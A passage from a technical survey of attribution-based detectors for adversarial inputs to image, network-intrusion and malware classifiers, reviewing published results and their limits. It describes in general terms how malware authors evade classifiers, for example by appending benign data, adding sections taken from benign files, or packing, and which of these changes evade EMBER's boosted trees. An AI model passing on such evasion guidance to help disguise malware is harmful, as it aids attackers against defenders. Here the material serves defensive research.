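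Interventional SHAP fills in the missing features with values from background files, regardless of the known features. Conditional SHAP averages over the values that are likely given the known features, so v(S) is the model's expected output for files that share those features. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) argue in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* that neither method reliably shows what is malicious about a file.

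They object that interventional SHAP scores impossible files. If two groups of features are statistically dependent, combining one group from one file with the other group from another produces vectors that don't follow the distribution of real files. For example, a vector might have the byte counts of a packed program and the readable strings of an unpacked one. The classifier wasn't trained on such vectors, yet its scores for them determine the attributions.

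Conditional SHAP can credit a feature that the classifier does not use. Suppose the classifier's output depends only on an entropy measurement, and the data also contain a related feature R. Mohseni and colleagues show that the attribution of R is half the difference between the average output among files with the same value of R and the average output among all files. If those averages are 0.8 and 0.4, R gets +0.2. In another collection of files, where the averages are 0.2 and 0.4, R gets −0.1 from the same classifier. Similarly, if m features all encode the same information, each gets 1/m of the credit, however many of them the classifier uses.

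Mohseni and colleagues trained boosted-tree detectors with LightGBM and XGBoost on EMBER's 2018 and 2024 collections and on BODMAS, another collection of Windows files. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.953 to 0.996. In the 2018 EMBER data and BODMAS, the byte counts, strings and entropy features were strongly correlated. In EMBER2024, the strongest dependence was among features that describe a file's structure and signature. These features were informative mainly in combination.

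They then added exact copies of features to the 2018 data. When they copied 20 features once each, the total attribution of the original 20 under LightGBM fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5%, compared with the 50% predicted by the theory. With up to 100 copies, the average loss was 44.6% for LightGBM and 37.9% for XGBoost. XGBoost's results were erratic, with some groups of features losing more than 80% and others briefly gaining. Detection performance did not change.

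This experiment supports the theory less directly than it seems to. Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed, but they explain the results by which of several identical features the trees split on, and that is determined during training. If training included the copies, the new model may have used them, and the credit SHAP gave them would have been correct. TreeSHAP also assigns zero attribution to a feature that no tree tests, so the common software for boosted trees avoids the most extreme case of crediting an unused feature.

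They propose treating SHAP as a limited diagnostic tool, stating which data distribution it assumes, and checking its results against knowledge of malware. A second-stage detector has weaker requirements, because if credit always divides between the same two features in the same way, the detector learns the divided pattern. Splitting a contribution of 3 into 1.5 and 1.5 changes the maximum and the standard deviation, but not the total absolute attribution.

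The detector needs credit to be divided among the features in a consistent way. XGBoost's erratic results suggest that a retrained base classifier could produce quite different signatures at the same accuracy, so the second stage would need retraining too. Updating the background set has a similar effect, and under conditional SHAP it can reverse the signs of the attributions.

### Attributions that break protocol rules

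An attribution method, like a careless attack, can produce flows that break protocol rules. A UDP flow can't have TCP flags, for example, but KernelSHAP may combine the flags of one flow with the protocol of another when it queries the model. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such queries affect attributions.

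The paper first proves that if any attribution method queries models only on vectors that obey the rules, two models with the same outputs on all such vectors get the same attributions. If the method uses slopes, the models' slopes must also match on those vectors. A method that queries vectors that break the rules can give different attributions to models that agree on every valid flow.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues then built protocol-aware versions of SHAP, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LIME. The new LIME repairs each randomly altered copy of a sample before scoring it, and KernelSHAP does the same with its mixed vectors. The new SHAP also uses only benign background samples. For integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, they replaced the all-zero reference with a real training flow near the decision boundary. They compared the old and new versions on four public traffic data sets, using a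 neural network, a random forest and boosted trees.

The change affected LIME most. In six of twelve combinations of model and data set, the standard version picked the same top features on every run, while the new version's top features had an average overlap of 0.575 between runs in those six. SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were perfectly repeatable in both versions. They were more repeatable than KernelSHAP was in Warnecke and colleagues' tests, but El-Mahmoud and colleagues describe these computations as deterministic under a fixed configuration.

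In the experiment most relevant to evasion, El-Mahmoud and colleagues attacked the neural network with the fast gradient sign method, repaired the altered flows so that they satisfied the rules, and compared the attributions before and after. The table gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two signatures point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The attack strength ε applies to features scaled from 0 to 1.

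| Method | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.695 | 0.285 | 0.038 |
| SHAP, protocol-aware | 0.698 | 0.166 | −0.004 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.316 | −0.025 |
| Integrated gradients, protocol-aware | 0.827 | 0.480 | 0.181 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.204 | −0.069 | −0.025 |
| DeepLIFT, protocol-aware | 0.810 | 0.516 | 0.266 |

El-Mahmoud and colleagues count high similarity as a success because an analyst wants an explanation that survives an attack. It could be a drawback for a second-stage detector, because a signature that hardly changes is hard to detect. Low similarity isn't enough for detection, because the detector doesn't have the original flow to compare against, so the altered signature has to fall outside the range of clean signatures. The comparison doesn't show whether it does, and it lacks a control that replaces the attack with harmless random changes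 of the same size.

The protocol rules may not have caused the improvement. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT improved, but their main change was the new reference flow, and neither checks every vector it uses against the rules. LIME does repair its altered copies, but its average similarity across the attack strengths fell slightly, from 0.153 to 0.132. El-Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested sampling, references and repair separately, or tried attacks that take the rules into account from the start.

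The remedy can also be slow. On boosted trees, it raised the average time for SHAP from 0.1 milliseconds to about two seconds, although the paper doesn't specify the hardware. A detector that needs only consistent attributions can probably do without the remedy, because scores for impossible flows are as repeatable as any others as long as the base classifier stays the same.

A detector trained on signatures from one combination of classifier and attribution method is unlikely to work on signatures from another. Feature rankings from different combinations had an average correlation of only 0.26 to 0.31, depending on the data set. Even a retrained classifier that labels every real flow the same way may score impossible flows differently, and ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal that the signatures had changed.

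## How does a second-stage detector turn attributions into an alarm?

The second stage reduces the attributions to a single suspicion score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The simplest detectors use one statistic of the attributions as the score. A supervised detector learns its score from the attributions of both clean and altered inputs. A one-class detector trains only on the attributions of clean inputs and scores a new input by how poorly its attributions fit them. Researchers developed these designs mostly on images, usually the CIFAR-10 photographs or the MNIST handwritten digits.

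### A threshold on one statistic

Yang and colleagues start from leave-one-out attributions of the predicted class's probability, with zero as the reference value. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so its signature takes 3,073 evaluations. The score is the interquartile range (IQR) of the attributions:

IQR = Q(0.75) − Q(0.25)

A quarter of the attributions lie below Q(0.25) and three quarters lie below Q(0.75). The IQR doesn't depend on extreme values, so raising the largest attribution from 0.3 to 0.9 doesn't change it. Yang and colleagues tried three measures of spread, and the IQR gave the highest AUC on each of three attacks, though the other two scored nearly as high.

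Setting the threshold requires only clean inputs. The defender scores a set of them, chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, and sets the threshold so that share of the scores lies above it. With 1,000 clean inputs and a target of 1%, ten scores lie above the threshold. With so few, sampling error alone would typically move the true false-alarm rate about 0.3 percentage points from the target. At the 0.1% that many malware-detection tasks require, the threshold would depend on a single input, and basing it on 100 would take 100,000 clean inputs.

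The false-alarm rate can shift further on new data. In *PASA*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) set their thresholds on held-out clean images and warn that the false-alarm rate on a test set is very unlikely to match the one they chose.

This kind of threshold doesn't depend on any particular attack, so in principle it should work as well on unseen attacks as on familiar ones. But it assumes that altered inputs have more widely spread attributions than clean ones. Bhusal and colleagues tested this with several attacks, computing the IQR from integrated gradients instead of leave-one-out. The average AUC was 0.90 on MNIST, 0.51 and 0.61 for two networks on CIFAR-10, and 0.45 and 0.47 for two networks on ImageNet. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on the better of the two CIFAR-10 networks, the threshold caught only 2.3% of the altered images at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%; random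 flagging at that rate would catch 1%. Yang and colleagues had found integrated gradients less effective than leave-one-out, so the IQR of leave-one-out attributions might have done better.

The ImageNet averages are low partly because some attacks usually reduced the IQR instead of increasing it. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the AUCs were 0.11 and 0.15, which means that a clean picture had the larger IQR in 85% to 89% of comparisons. The basic iterative method, which repeats the fast gradient sign step several times, gave AUCs of 0.15 to 0.19. The reversal seems to be real, because Saito and Wang also found smaller attributions in pictures altered by this method on ImageNet. A detector could flag both unusually large and unusually small ranges, but it would have to divide its allowance of false alarms between the two.

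The best statistic also varies with the data. *SoK* compares two statistics on pictures altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), which also applies the fast gradient sign method repeatedly. A scaled IQR caught 93.6% of them on MNIST but 82.9% on CIFAR-10. The median absolute deviation, which measures how far a typical attribution lies from the median, caught 82.4% on MNIST and 93.5% on CIFAR-10. Setting the threshold requires no altered inputs, but choosing the statistic and the direction probably does.

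Bhusal and colleagues' own detector has the same hidden requirement. It adds random noise to an input and measures how far the network's outputs and the integrated gradients move. On MNIST, they moved less for clean pictures than for altered ones, while on CIFAR-10 they moved more. On the CIFAR-10 network where the IQR had an average AUC of 0.61, this detector had 0.93. However, the researchers chose the amount of noise that best revealed pictures altered by attacks that limit the change to each pixel. On an attack that limits the overall change instead, the AUC was only 0.59.

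### Combining several layers

The single-layer version of Yang and colleagues' detector misses altered pictures that the network misclassifies with high confidence. A given change in log-odds moves a probability far less near 100% than near 50%, so nearly all of these pictures' attributions are close to zero and their IQR is small. The same is true of clean pictures that the network classifies confidently.

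The full detector, ML-LOO, therefore adds the attributions for neurons in the middle layers. Some uncertainty should remain there, Yang and colleagues reason, because an altered picture starts out looking almost identical to the original and moves towards the wrong class gradually, layer by layer. These attributions require no further evaluations, because the network computes the middle layers anyway on its way to the output. Each neuron n now has its own range, IQRₙ, and the scales differ. A logistic regression combines them into one score:

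score = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = b + Σ wₙ × IQRₙ

The regression has to learn the weights wₙ from both clean and altered pictures, so ML-LOO is a supervised detector, although it developed from a simple threshold.

For each attack, Yang and colleagues altered 2,000 images that the network had classified correctly. They trained the detector on 1,000 of the altered images and their originals, and tested it on the rest. The images came from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The attacks included DeepFool; the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's decisions; and JSMA, which tries to change as few pixels as possible.

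The ML-LOO paper compares its detector with three others that use the network's internal activity but no attributions. The first combines a density estimate with the model's uncertainty. The second, LID, measures how an input's neighbours are spread around it. The third, the Mahalanobis detector, measures how far the activity for an input is from the typical activity of each class. The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, a common type of image network, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

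| Attack | Density and uncertainty | LID | Mahalanobis | ML-LOO | ML-LOO's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 1% | 55% | 57% | 86% | 0.995 |
| DeepFool | 1% | 57% | 60% | 89% | 0.994 |
| Boundary | 3% | 64% | 60% | 92% | 0.997 |
| PGD | 54% | 52% | 41% | 96% | 0.999 |
| Fast gradient sign | 4% | 29% | 4% | 82% | 0.997 |
| JSMA | 1% | 49% | 45% | 46% | 0.981 |

On MNIST, ML-LOO caught at least 98% of the altered pictures from every attack at the same false-alarm rate. But its advantage depended on the network. On CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet, a deeper type of network, the Mahalanobis detector caught 48% of the Carlini–Wagner pictures and ML-LOO caught 33%. The Mahalanobis detector also did better on this network against DeepFool, the Boundary Attack and JSMA.

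A detector with a high AUC can still miss most attacks when the false-alarm rate must be low. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.958 against the Carlini–Wagner attack. It caught 88% of the altered pictures at a false-alarm rate of 10%, but only 7% at a rate of 1%.

Yang and colleagues tested ML-LOO on unseen attacks by training it only on Carlini–Wagner images and running it on images from the other attacks. The next table compares its detection rates with those of versions trained on the attack being tested, again for the CIFAR-10 ResNet at a 1% false-alarm rate.

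| Attack in the test | Trained on the same attack | Trained only on Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 89% | 72% |
| Boundary | 92% | 82% |
| JSMA | 46% | 45% |
| PGD | 96% | 21% |
| Fast gradient sign | 82% | 4% |

Like the Carlini–Wagner attack, DeepFool, the Boundary Attack and JSMA are designed to keep the change as small as possible, so their images probably end up in similar places just past the decision boundary. PGD and the fast gradient sign method move within a fixed limit and can go well past the boundary. The detector seems to have learned to recognize small changes.

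A detector can miss even an attack it was trained on when the attack's settings change. At a 1% false-alarm rate, ML-LOO trained on mixed-confidence Carlini–Wagner images caught 87% of high-confidence images, 25% of mixed ones and 12% of low-confidence ones. The rival detectors caught at most 4% of the mixed images.

### A classifier trained on clean and altered signatures

A supervised detector can also use the attributions without first reducing them to a measure of spread. Saito and Wang trained a logistic regression and a random forest on SHAP values, using 10,000 pairs of clean and altered ImageNet pictures and holding back a fifth for testing. The logistic regression was right about 99% of the time and the random forest 99.8% or more. Both models could learn from the examples that altered pictures had smaller attributions, so they avoided the problem this reversal causes for a fixed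 threshold. But every altered picture came from the basic iterative method at a single strength, so the result doesn't show how well the detectors would work on other attacks or strengths.

Fidel and colleagues repeatedly picked a clean picture, one of many attacks, its settings and a wrong target class at random, and kept the altered picture if the network assigned it to the target class. They then computed the signatures with DeepExplainer. A signature has 640 numbers for a CIFAR-10 picture and 1,280 for an MNIST picture, because the MNIST network has twice as many neurons in its second-to-last layer.

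The detector was a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 16 units and one output between 0 and 1. The CIFAR-10 training set had 19,463 clean and 10,134 altered signatures, and the MNIST training set had 27,239 clean and 26,500 altered ones. On new MNIST pictures altered by the same attacks, the AUC was 0.967, almost the same as on CIFAR-10.

Fidel and colleagues then left out one attack at a time, retrained the detector on the others and tested it on the missing one. Leaving out an attack hardly changed the AUC on either MNIST, where it was 0.973, or CIFAR-10. However, they counted the same algorithm with a different distance measure as a separate attack. When they left out one version of PGD, the training set could still contain another, as well as the closely related basic iterative method.

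Training on a variety of attacks probably helps too. Fidel and colleagues trained their detector on many attacks, whereas the version of ML-LOO that did so badly on the fast gradient sign method had trained on only one. They recommend adding new attacks to the training set as researchers discover them, much as antivirus companies update their signatures.

It is safer to set a supervised detector's alarm threshold on clean inputs, as for a single statistic, than to treat its output as a probability and flag everything above 0.5. The CIFAR-10 training set had about one altered picture for every two clean ones. Suppose the output is an accurate probability for that mixture, and the detector then works on a stream with one evasive input per thousand clean ones. An input with an output of 0.5 would have only a 0.2% chance of being evasive, and the output would have to exceed 0.998 before the input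 was more likely to be evasive than clean. Fidel and colleagues did not choose a threshold. They reported whole curves and added that detection rates were high for most attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

### A detector trained only on clean signatures

A one-class detector avoids the need for a collection of attacks. The usual choice is an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes its input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from the code. The code is too short to store everything, so the network has to learn which patterns are common in its training data. If â is the rebuilt version of a signature a with d numbers, the reconstruction error is

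E = (1/d) × Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)²

Training the autoencoder on clean signatures makes E small for similar signatures. An altered input may have a combination of attributions that the autoencoder has not learned to reconstruct, which makes E large. The defender can set a threshold on E using only clean inputs, and an unseen attack should raise an alarm if it changes the signature enough. However, a harmless input unlike the training data may also raise an alarm. If an evasive input is included in the training data unnoticed, the autoencoder learns to reconstruct similar inputs, which may then raise no alarm.

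Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, built a detector of this kind for MNIST. Their signatures were plain gradients, one number for each of the 784 pixels, which the autoencoder compressed to 64 numbers. They trained a separate autoencoder for each digit, because a picture labelled 1 has a very different signature from one labelled 8. A new picture goes to the autoencoder for its predicted digit, which has its own threshold, though Ko and Lim do not recommend a particular value. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the average AUC was 0.958 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.994 for PGD.

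A defence against evasion would need only one of these autoencoders. The base classifier labels every evasive input benign, so the detector can train only on clean inputs with that label. Some of those inputs will be ordinary malware that the classifier missed. Leaving them in teaches the detector to accept similar malware, but removing them requires knowing which they are.

In *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, Watson and Al Moubayed compared supervised and one-class detectors on the same data. Their base classifiers predicted an enlarged heart from chest X-rays, and deaths and high blood pressure from two sets of health records, which provided an early test outside images. They tried an ordinary autoencoder and a variational one, which represents the code as a probability distribution. The table gives each detector's accuracy on the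 X-rays under the PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks.

| Detector | Trained and tested on the same attack | Trained on one, tested on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, simple network | 99–100% | 46–58% |
| Supervised, convolutional network | 100% | 55–65% |
| ML-LOO | 71–78% | 71% |
| Autoencoder | 79% | 77–79% |
| Variational autoencoder | 85–88% | 86–88% |

The supervised detectors were almost perfect on the attack they were trained on and nearly useless on the other. The variational autoencoder made more mistakes than they did on familiar attacks, but it performed almost as well on unfamiliar attacks as on familiar ones.

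The autoencoders trained on clean signatures, but a support vector machine then learned from both clean and altered X-rays which reconstruction errors to flag. This is why the table lists a "training attack" for the autoencoders. The support vector machine's only input was the reconstruction error, so it had little chance to overfit to one attack. Replacing it with a threshold set on the errors from clean X-rays would remove the need for altered examples.

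On the health records, the one-class approach did much worse. On the first set, the simple supervised network was the most accurate at 77%, while the two autoencoders reached 65% and 66%. On the second set, the supervised network reached 81% and both autoencoders 53%, which is little better than guessing if about half of the records were altered. Watson and Al Moubayed suggest that the attack on the records was harder to detect because it selects which features to change and so disturbs the SHAP values less. Malware authors do something similar when they add a few well-chosen features to an app.

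Of the X-rays that the autoencoders misclassified, 40% showed an enlarged heart, compared with 29% of the whole data set. A single threshold can thus give two groups of clean inputs quite different false-alarm rates, even if the overall rate looks acceptable. A separate threshold for each predicted class, as in Ko and Lim's detector, might help, but not if the groups are kinds of benign software that share one label.

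An attacker who knows about the second stage poses a problem for every design. Bhusal and colleagues modified PGD so that it also kept the network's outputs and integrated gradients close to those of the original picture. Every altered picture still fooled the classifier, and their detector's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.69. The attack took 28 seconds per picture instead of 0.065, which would not deter many malware authors. The published version of Yang and colleagues' paper reports competitive performance against an attacker with complete access to the detector. Fidel and colleagues left such attacks for future work, noting that an attacker can't easily follow gradients through the SHAP calculation.

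### Yes/no, sparse and constrained features

Retraining alone isn't enough to adapt these detectors from images to programs. The IQR doesn't work on Drebin's features. If the reference value is zero, an app with 60 of the roughly 545,000 strings has at most 60 non-zero attributions. Both quartiles are then zero, so the IQR is zero for every app, disguised or not. The median absolute deviation fails for the same reason. A background set would give the absent strings attributions too, but the quartiles would then mostly describe strings that the app doesn't contain. A better option is to compute the statistic only over the strings that are present.

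Text is a closer match than pictures, because a word is either in a sentence or not. In *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022), Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues study attacks that replace a few words in a text with similar ones until a classifier changes its verdict. Their detector replaces each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and records the classifier's remaining margin:

mᵢ = score of the originally predicted class − highest score of any other class

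A negative margin means that removing the word changes the verdict. One attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly" in a hostile film review, and the classifier then labelled the review positive. The margin was −3.64 without "tough" and −2.75 without "silly". In the original review, removing even the most important word left a margin of +3.43.

The detector sorts the margins, pads the list with zeros to a fixed length and passes it to a set of boosted decision trees. Sorting discards the identity of each word, so the detector can handle words that weren't in its training data. This would suit Android apps, which also contain a small and varying selection from a huge vocabulary, and would shorten the signature from 545,000 numbers to perhaps a few hundred.

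Mosca and colleagues trained the detector on 1,500 clean and 1,500 altered film reviews, using a single attack. Its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 92.1 on new reviews altered by that attack and 88.0 to 94.2 on reviews altered by three others. On a different collection of film reviews, the score fell to between 68.5 and 74.1. Changing the data mattered more than changing the attack, which isn't surprising because all the attacks replace words. The researchers also found that only a few of the margins carry a strong signal, so the IQR, which ignores extremes, could easily miss it.

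The same calculation works for the linear example from earlier, where the classifier labels an app malicious if its score is zero or more. After the attacker adds three features that weigh −0.9 each, the malware's score is −0.5. Removing any one of them raises the score to 0.4, and the classifier labels the app malicious again. The ordinary benign app scores −2.2, and removing its only −0.9 feature raises the score to −1.3, so its label stays benign. But if the attacker adds six features, the malware's score falls to −3.2, and removing one raises it only to −2.3, so the malware is still labeled benign. An attacker who moves the score well past the decision boundary can therefore evade this detector, as well as the single-layer IQR, unless the detector removes several features at once.

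Sparse signatures also cause trouble for an autoencoder. If nearly every attribution is zero, a network that always outputs zeros has a tiny average error, and training may improve little on it. Its reconstruction error is then the sum of the squared attributions divided by d. In the linear example, that sum is 8.72 for the malware with three added features and 8.91 for a harmless app with eleven features that weigh −0.9 each. A threshold that catches the malware would therefore also flag the harmless app, simply because it has many features. Shorter signatures, such as totals for each of Drebin's eight sets of strings, would reduce this problem but lose detail.

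Network flows are easier to handle. In Sharma and colleagues' detector for connected devices, flows have only 39 features, few of which are always zero, so an autoencoder can take the whole attribution signature as input.

Fidel and colleagues' signatures contain fewer useful numbers when there are only two classes. The probabilities of "malicious" and "benign" add up to one, so a neuron that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. A layer of 64 neurons would supply 64 useful numbers, compared with 640 for ten classes. The signature also no longer shows which of many classes the input partly resembles, which Fidel and colleagues hoped to detect.

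Random noise is also harder to use as a probe on apps than on images, because a permission is either present or absent and can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can. A version of Bhusal and colleagues' detector for apps would have to add or remove whole features, which might produce a combination that no real app could have.

A supervised detector trained on feature-space attacks may learn to recognise impossible values, such as 0.1 for a permission, which can only be 0 or 1, and then miss real evasive apps. A one-class detector can't learn this shortcut in training, but testing it on impossible vectors can still inflate its measured detection rate.

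To avoid this, a supervised detector needs thousands of altered programs that still work. These are much harder to make than altered pictures, but it is possible for Windows, where Košťál and Jureček's five generators produced more than 44,000 altered files. A one-class detector needs far fewer because it uses them only for testing.

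## What has been shown on Android and Windows malware?

Nobody appears to have published a test of an attribution-based detector on evasive malware with Drebin or EMBER features. The method is better tested on images and on network traffic, where Sharma and colleagues applied it. Melis and colleagues reviewed earlier uses of explanations to catch attacks, and the only detector they named was Fidel and colleagues', which is for images. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on a network trained on EMBER features, but it uses the activity of the neurons rather than attributions.

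The evidence on malware is therefore indirect. It concerns how attributions relate to the difficulty of evasion and whether they change when an attacker modifies a file.

### Even attributions and robust Android classifiers

An attacker who can add only a few features to an app does best against a classifier that relies on only a few. Melis and colleagues therefore expected malware with evenly spread attributions to be harder to disguise. They measured evenness in two ways. Take the m largest attributions by absolute size, and let F(k) be the share of their total that the k largest account for. Then

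E₁ = 2/(m − 1) × [m − Σ F(k)], summed over k from 1 to m

E₂ = Σ |aᵢ| / (m × max |aᵢ|)

The unaltered malware in the linear example has attributions of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2. Its values of F are 0.54, 0.95 and 1, so E₁ is 0.51. E₂ is 3.7 / (3 × 2.0), or 0.62. Both measures equal 1 when all the attributions are the same size. Melis and colleagues set m to 1,000.

They trained five classifiers on Drebin's features. Three were support vector machines: the standard linear one, the hardened one with limited weights, and a non-linear one with an RBF kernel, which compares each app with training examples. The other two were logistic regression and ridge regression, both linear. The apps came from the original Drebin period, 2010 to 2012, and from a newer collection called Tesseract, which has 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016.

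The attack added features to the vectors of malicious apps. Each app's robustness was the average of e^(−loss) over attacks of increasing size. The loss is small when the classifier confidently labels the app malicious. The table shows how closely the ranking of apps by robustness matched their ranking by the evenness of their integrated gradients attributions. A value of 1 means the rankings were identical, and 0 means they were unrelated.

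| Classifier | E₁, Drebin | E₂, Drebin | E₁, Tesseract | E₂, Tesseract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Hardened linear version | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Non-linear version | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.45 |

The relationship is strong on the older apps and much weaker on the newer ones. Melis and colleagues write that all the Tesseract correlations had p-values below 0.01, but their table lists higher p-values for ridge regression and, on E₂, for the standard linear support vector machine.

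In one of their examples, a FakeInstaller sample, E₁ was 73% under the hardened classifier and 46% under the non-linear one. The attacker had to add 31 features to evade the hardened classifier and fewer to evade the other. In a second example, a sample from the Plankton family, E₁ was nearly the same under both classifiers (63% and 61%), and evasion took 39 and 31 added features, respectively. E₂ for this sample was 53% under the hardened classifier and 26% under the non-linear one, so it exaggerated the difference between them.

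The results also depended on the attribution method. In a linear classifier, the plain gradient is the same for every app, so its evenness can't distinguish one app from another. For the non-linear classifier on Tesseract, the rank correlation between the plain gradient's E₁ and robustness was −0.64, the opposite of what Melis and colleagues expected. Ko and Lim's image detector used plain gradients, so it is a poor candidate for Drebin's features.

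These results show how hard a malicious app would be to disguise, not whether someone has disguised it. A threshold on evenness could in principle detect disguised malware, but it could also flag harmless apps. In the linear example, with m set to 6, adding three features that weigh −0.9 each raises E₁ from 0.21 to 0.66 and E₂ from 0.31 to 0.53. A harmless app with six such features and nothing else would score 1 on both measures, so any threshold that caught the malware would flag that app too.

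### Do attributions reflect the attacker's changes?

Amich and Eshete measured the average share of changed features that still pushed towards "malicious", given earlier. They also counted the altered samples whose changes correlated strongly with the explanation. With only two classes, a strong correlation means that more than half of a sample's changed features pushed towards "benign".

The sandbox features cover a program's system calls, the system files it used and the libraries it loaded. Amich and Eshete also attacked a handwritten-digit classifier and explained its predictions with SHAP instead of LIME.

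| Features | Classifier | Accuracy after the attack | Samples with strongly correlated changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Boosted trees | 56.06% | 95.03% |
| EMBER | Neural network | 12.08% | 96.72% |
| Sandbox | Neural network | 6.05% | 34.56% |
| Sandbox | Logistic regression | 21.75% | 34.96% |
| Sandbox | Random forest | 18.61% | 36.09% |
| Sandbox | Decision tree | 7.8% | 66.85% |
| Sandbox | Extra trees | 16.27% | 33.41% |
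| MNIST digits | Convolutional network | 33.1% | 44.31% |

The paper's formula for the last column counts only successful evasions but divides by all altered samples. The boosted trees still classified 56.06% of those samples correctly, so the formula could give at most 43.94% for them, but the paper reports 95.03%. The reported figures are presumably percentages of the successful evasions.

Amich and Eshete's main result is that an average of 45% of altered samples had weakly correlated changes. This average combines very different results for two sets of malware features. On EMBER features, the explanation nearly always indicated that most of the changes helped the evasion. On sandbox features, four of the five classifiers made about two-thirds of their mistakes on samples where the explanation did not indicate that most of the changes helped.

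Some of these changes probably had attributions close to zero. For the neural network on sandbox features, only 33% of the changed features pushed towards "malicious" on average, yet in 65% of the samples, half or fewer pushed towards "benign". A second-stage detector can find little in a change with no attribution. The attacker may have added features that the model ignores, or LIME may have missed their effect.

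A weak correlation doesn't rule out detection. On average, 49.4% of the changes to the digits still supported the correct digit, but Fidel and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.967 against other attacks on pictures from the same collection. The strong correlation on EMBER features also doesn't show that detection would work, because a defender doesn't know which features the attacker changed, and ordinary benign files also have many features that push towards "benign".

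*PhilaeX* (2022) describes a similar check on Android. A genetic algorithm produced 499 altered malicious apps by adding permissions until each app evaded a support vector machine. An explanation counted as good if enough of the added permissions had positive attributions. As the required share rose from 0% to 90%, the number of good explanations fell faster for SHAP than for PhilaeX, the explanation method the paper introduces. A SHAP signature may therefore miss some of the permissions that made an evasion succeed.

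*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024), a study outside security, comes closer to what a detector has to do. It reports the share of altered samples that had at least one SHAP value outside the normal range for clean data. On intensive-care records, that share was typically below 7% for most of the models, which were collections of decision trees like EMBER's baseline. A detector that checks each attribution separately would miss nearly all such samples, though one that considers combinations of attributions might do better. The result may also not carry over to malware, where attacks often change many more features than an attack on a short medical record can.

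### How file changes affect EMBER features

A real attack on a Windows program changes the file, and the feature extractor determines which changes reach the classifier. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) distinguishes padding, which fills unused space without altering the file's structure, from section injection, which also adds an entry to the table of the file's sections. Packing hides most of the original program.

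The next table shows the typical effects, worked out from the definitions of the 2,351 features in EMBER's first version. *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability* (2020) gives the sizes of the string, section and import groups.

| Feature group | Features | Appended data | Added section | Packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte frequencies | 256 | Move towards those of the added data | Same as for appended data | Become more even |
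| Byte values by entropy | 256 | Include the added data's entropy | Same as for appended data | Move towards high entropy |
| Readable strings | 104 | Change if the data contain text | Same as for appended data | Lose most original strings |
| General properties and header | 72 | File size grows | File size and size in memory grow | Sizes, counts and other fields change |
| Sections | 255 | Little or no change | Gain a name, size and entropy | Describe the packed layout |
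| Imports | 1,280 | No change | No change | Lose most original entries |
| Exports | 128 | No change | No change | May lose entries |

Byte frequencies are shares of the whole file, so an attacker can lower them without removing anything. Suppose a byte value makes up 5% of a program and 1% of some harmless data of the same length. Appending the data lowers the byte's frequency to 3%. So the earlier argument, that an attacker who only adds features must outweigh all the malicious evidence, doesn't apply to byte frequencies. It still applies to imports, which appended data and new sections don't change. After such an attack, the imports would probably keep much of their malicious contribution, while the bytes, strings and sizes would contribute more towards "benign". This is only a rough prediction, because boosted trees can change the contribution of a feature that the attacker never touched,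 and Mohseni and colleagues found that SHAP can shift credit between related features.

Packing hides a program's imports and strings, which leaves less of the original evidence to outweigh. It can also make the program look more malicious. *Evading Malware Classifiers via Monte Carlo Mutant Feature Discovery* (2021) reports that malware in EMBER's 2018 training data has, on average, higher-entropy strings and fewer imports and exports than benign software. Packing usually moves a program further in both directions. Even so, Košťál and Jureček report that packing was the most consistently effective change in Gym-malware, an early attack generator. The packed file's signature might contain little sign of the original malware, and its unusual features might be ones that harmless packed programs share.

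A different feature extractor can also make an attack invisible to both stages. The defence in *Against All Odds* (2020) passes each file to the extractor only up to the program's declared size in memory. Data beyond that point can't change the features or the attributions, so it can't help the attacker.

Imran, Appice and Malerba (2024) provide the best measurements of how attributions change when real files are altered, in *Evaluating Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Machine Learning Models*. They altered Windows malware with five attacks until it evaded MalConv, a neural network that classifies a file from its raw bytes. They then ran EMBER's boosted trees on the files and compared the 20 features with the largest average SHAP values before and after the attacks.

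| Change to the file | Top 20 features | Evasion of the boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to the old DOS header | Same order | None |
| Filling gaps and appending data | Few changes | None |
| Shifting the first section to insert data | Many changes | Some |
| Enlarging the DOS header to insert data | Many changes | More |
| Adding sections taken from benign files | Many changes | Most |

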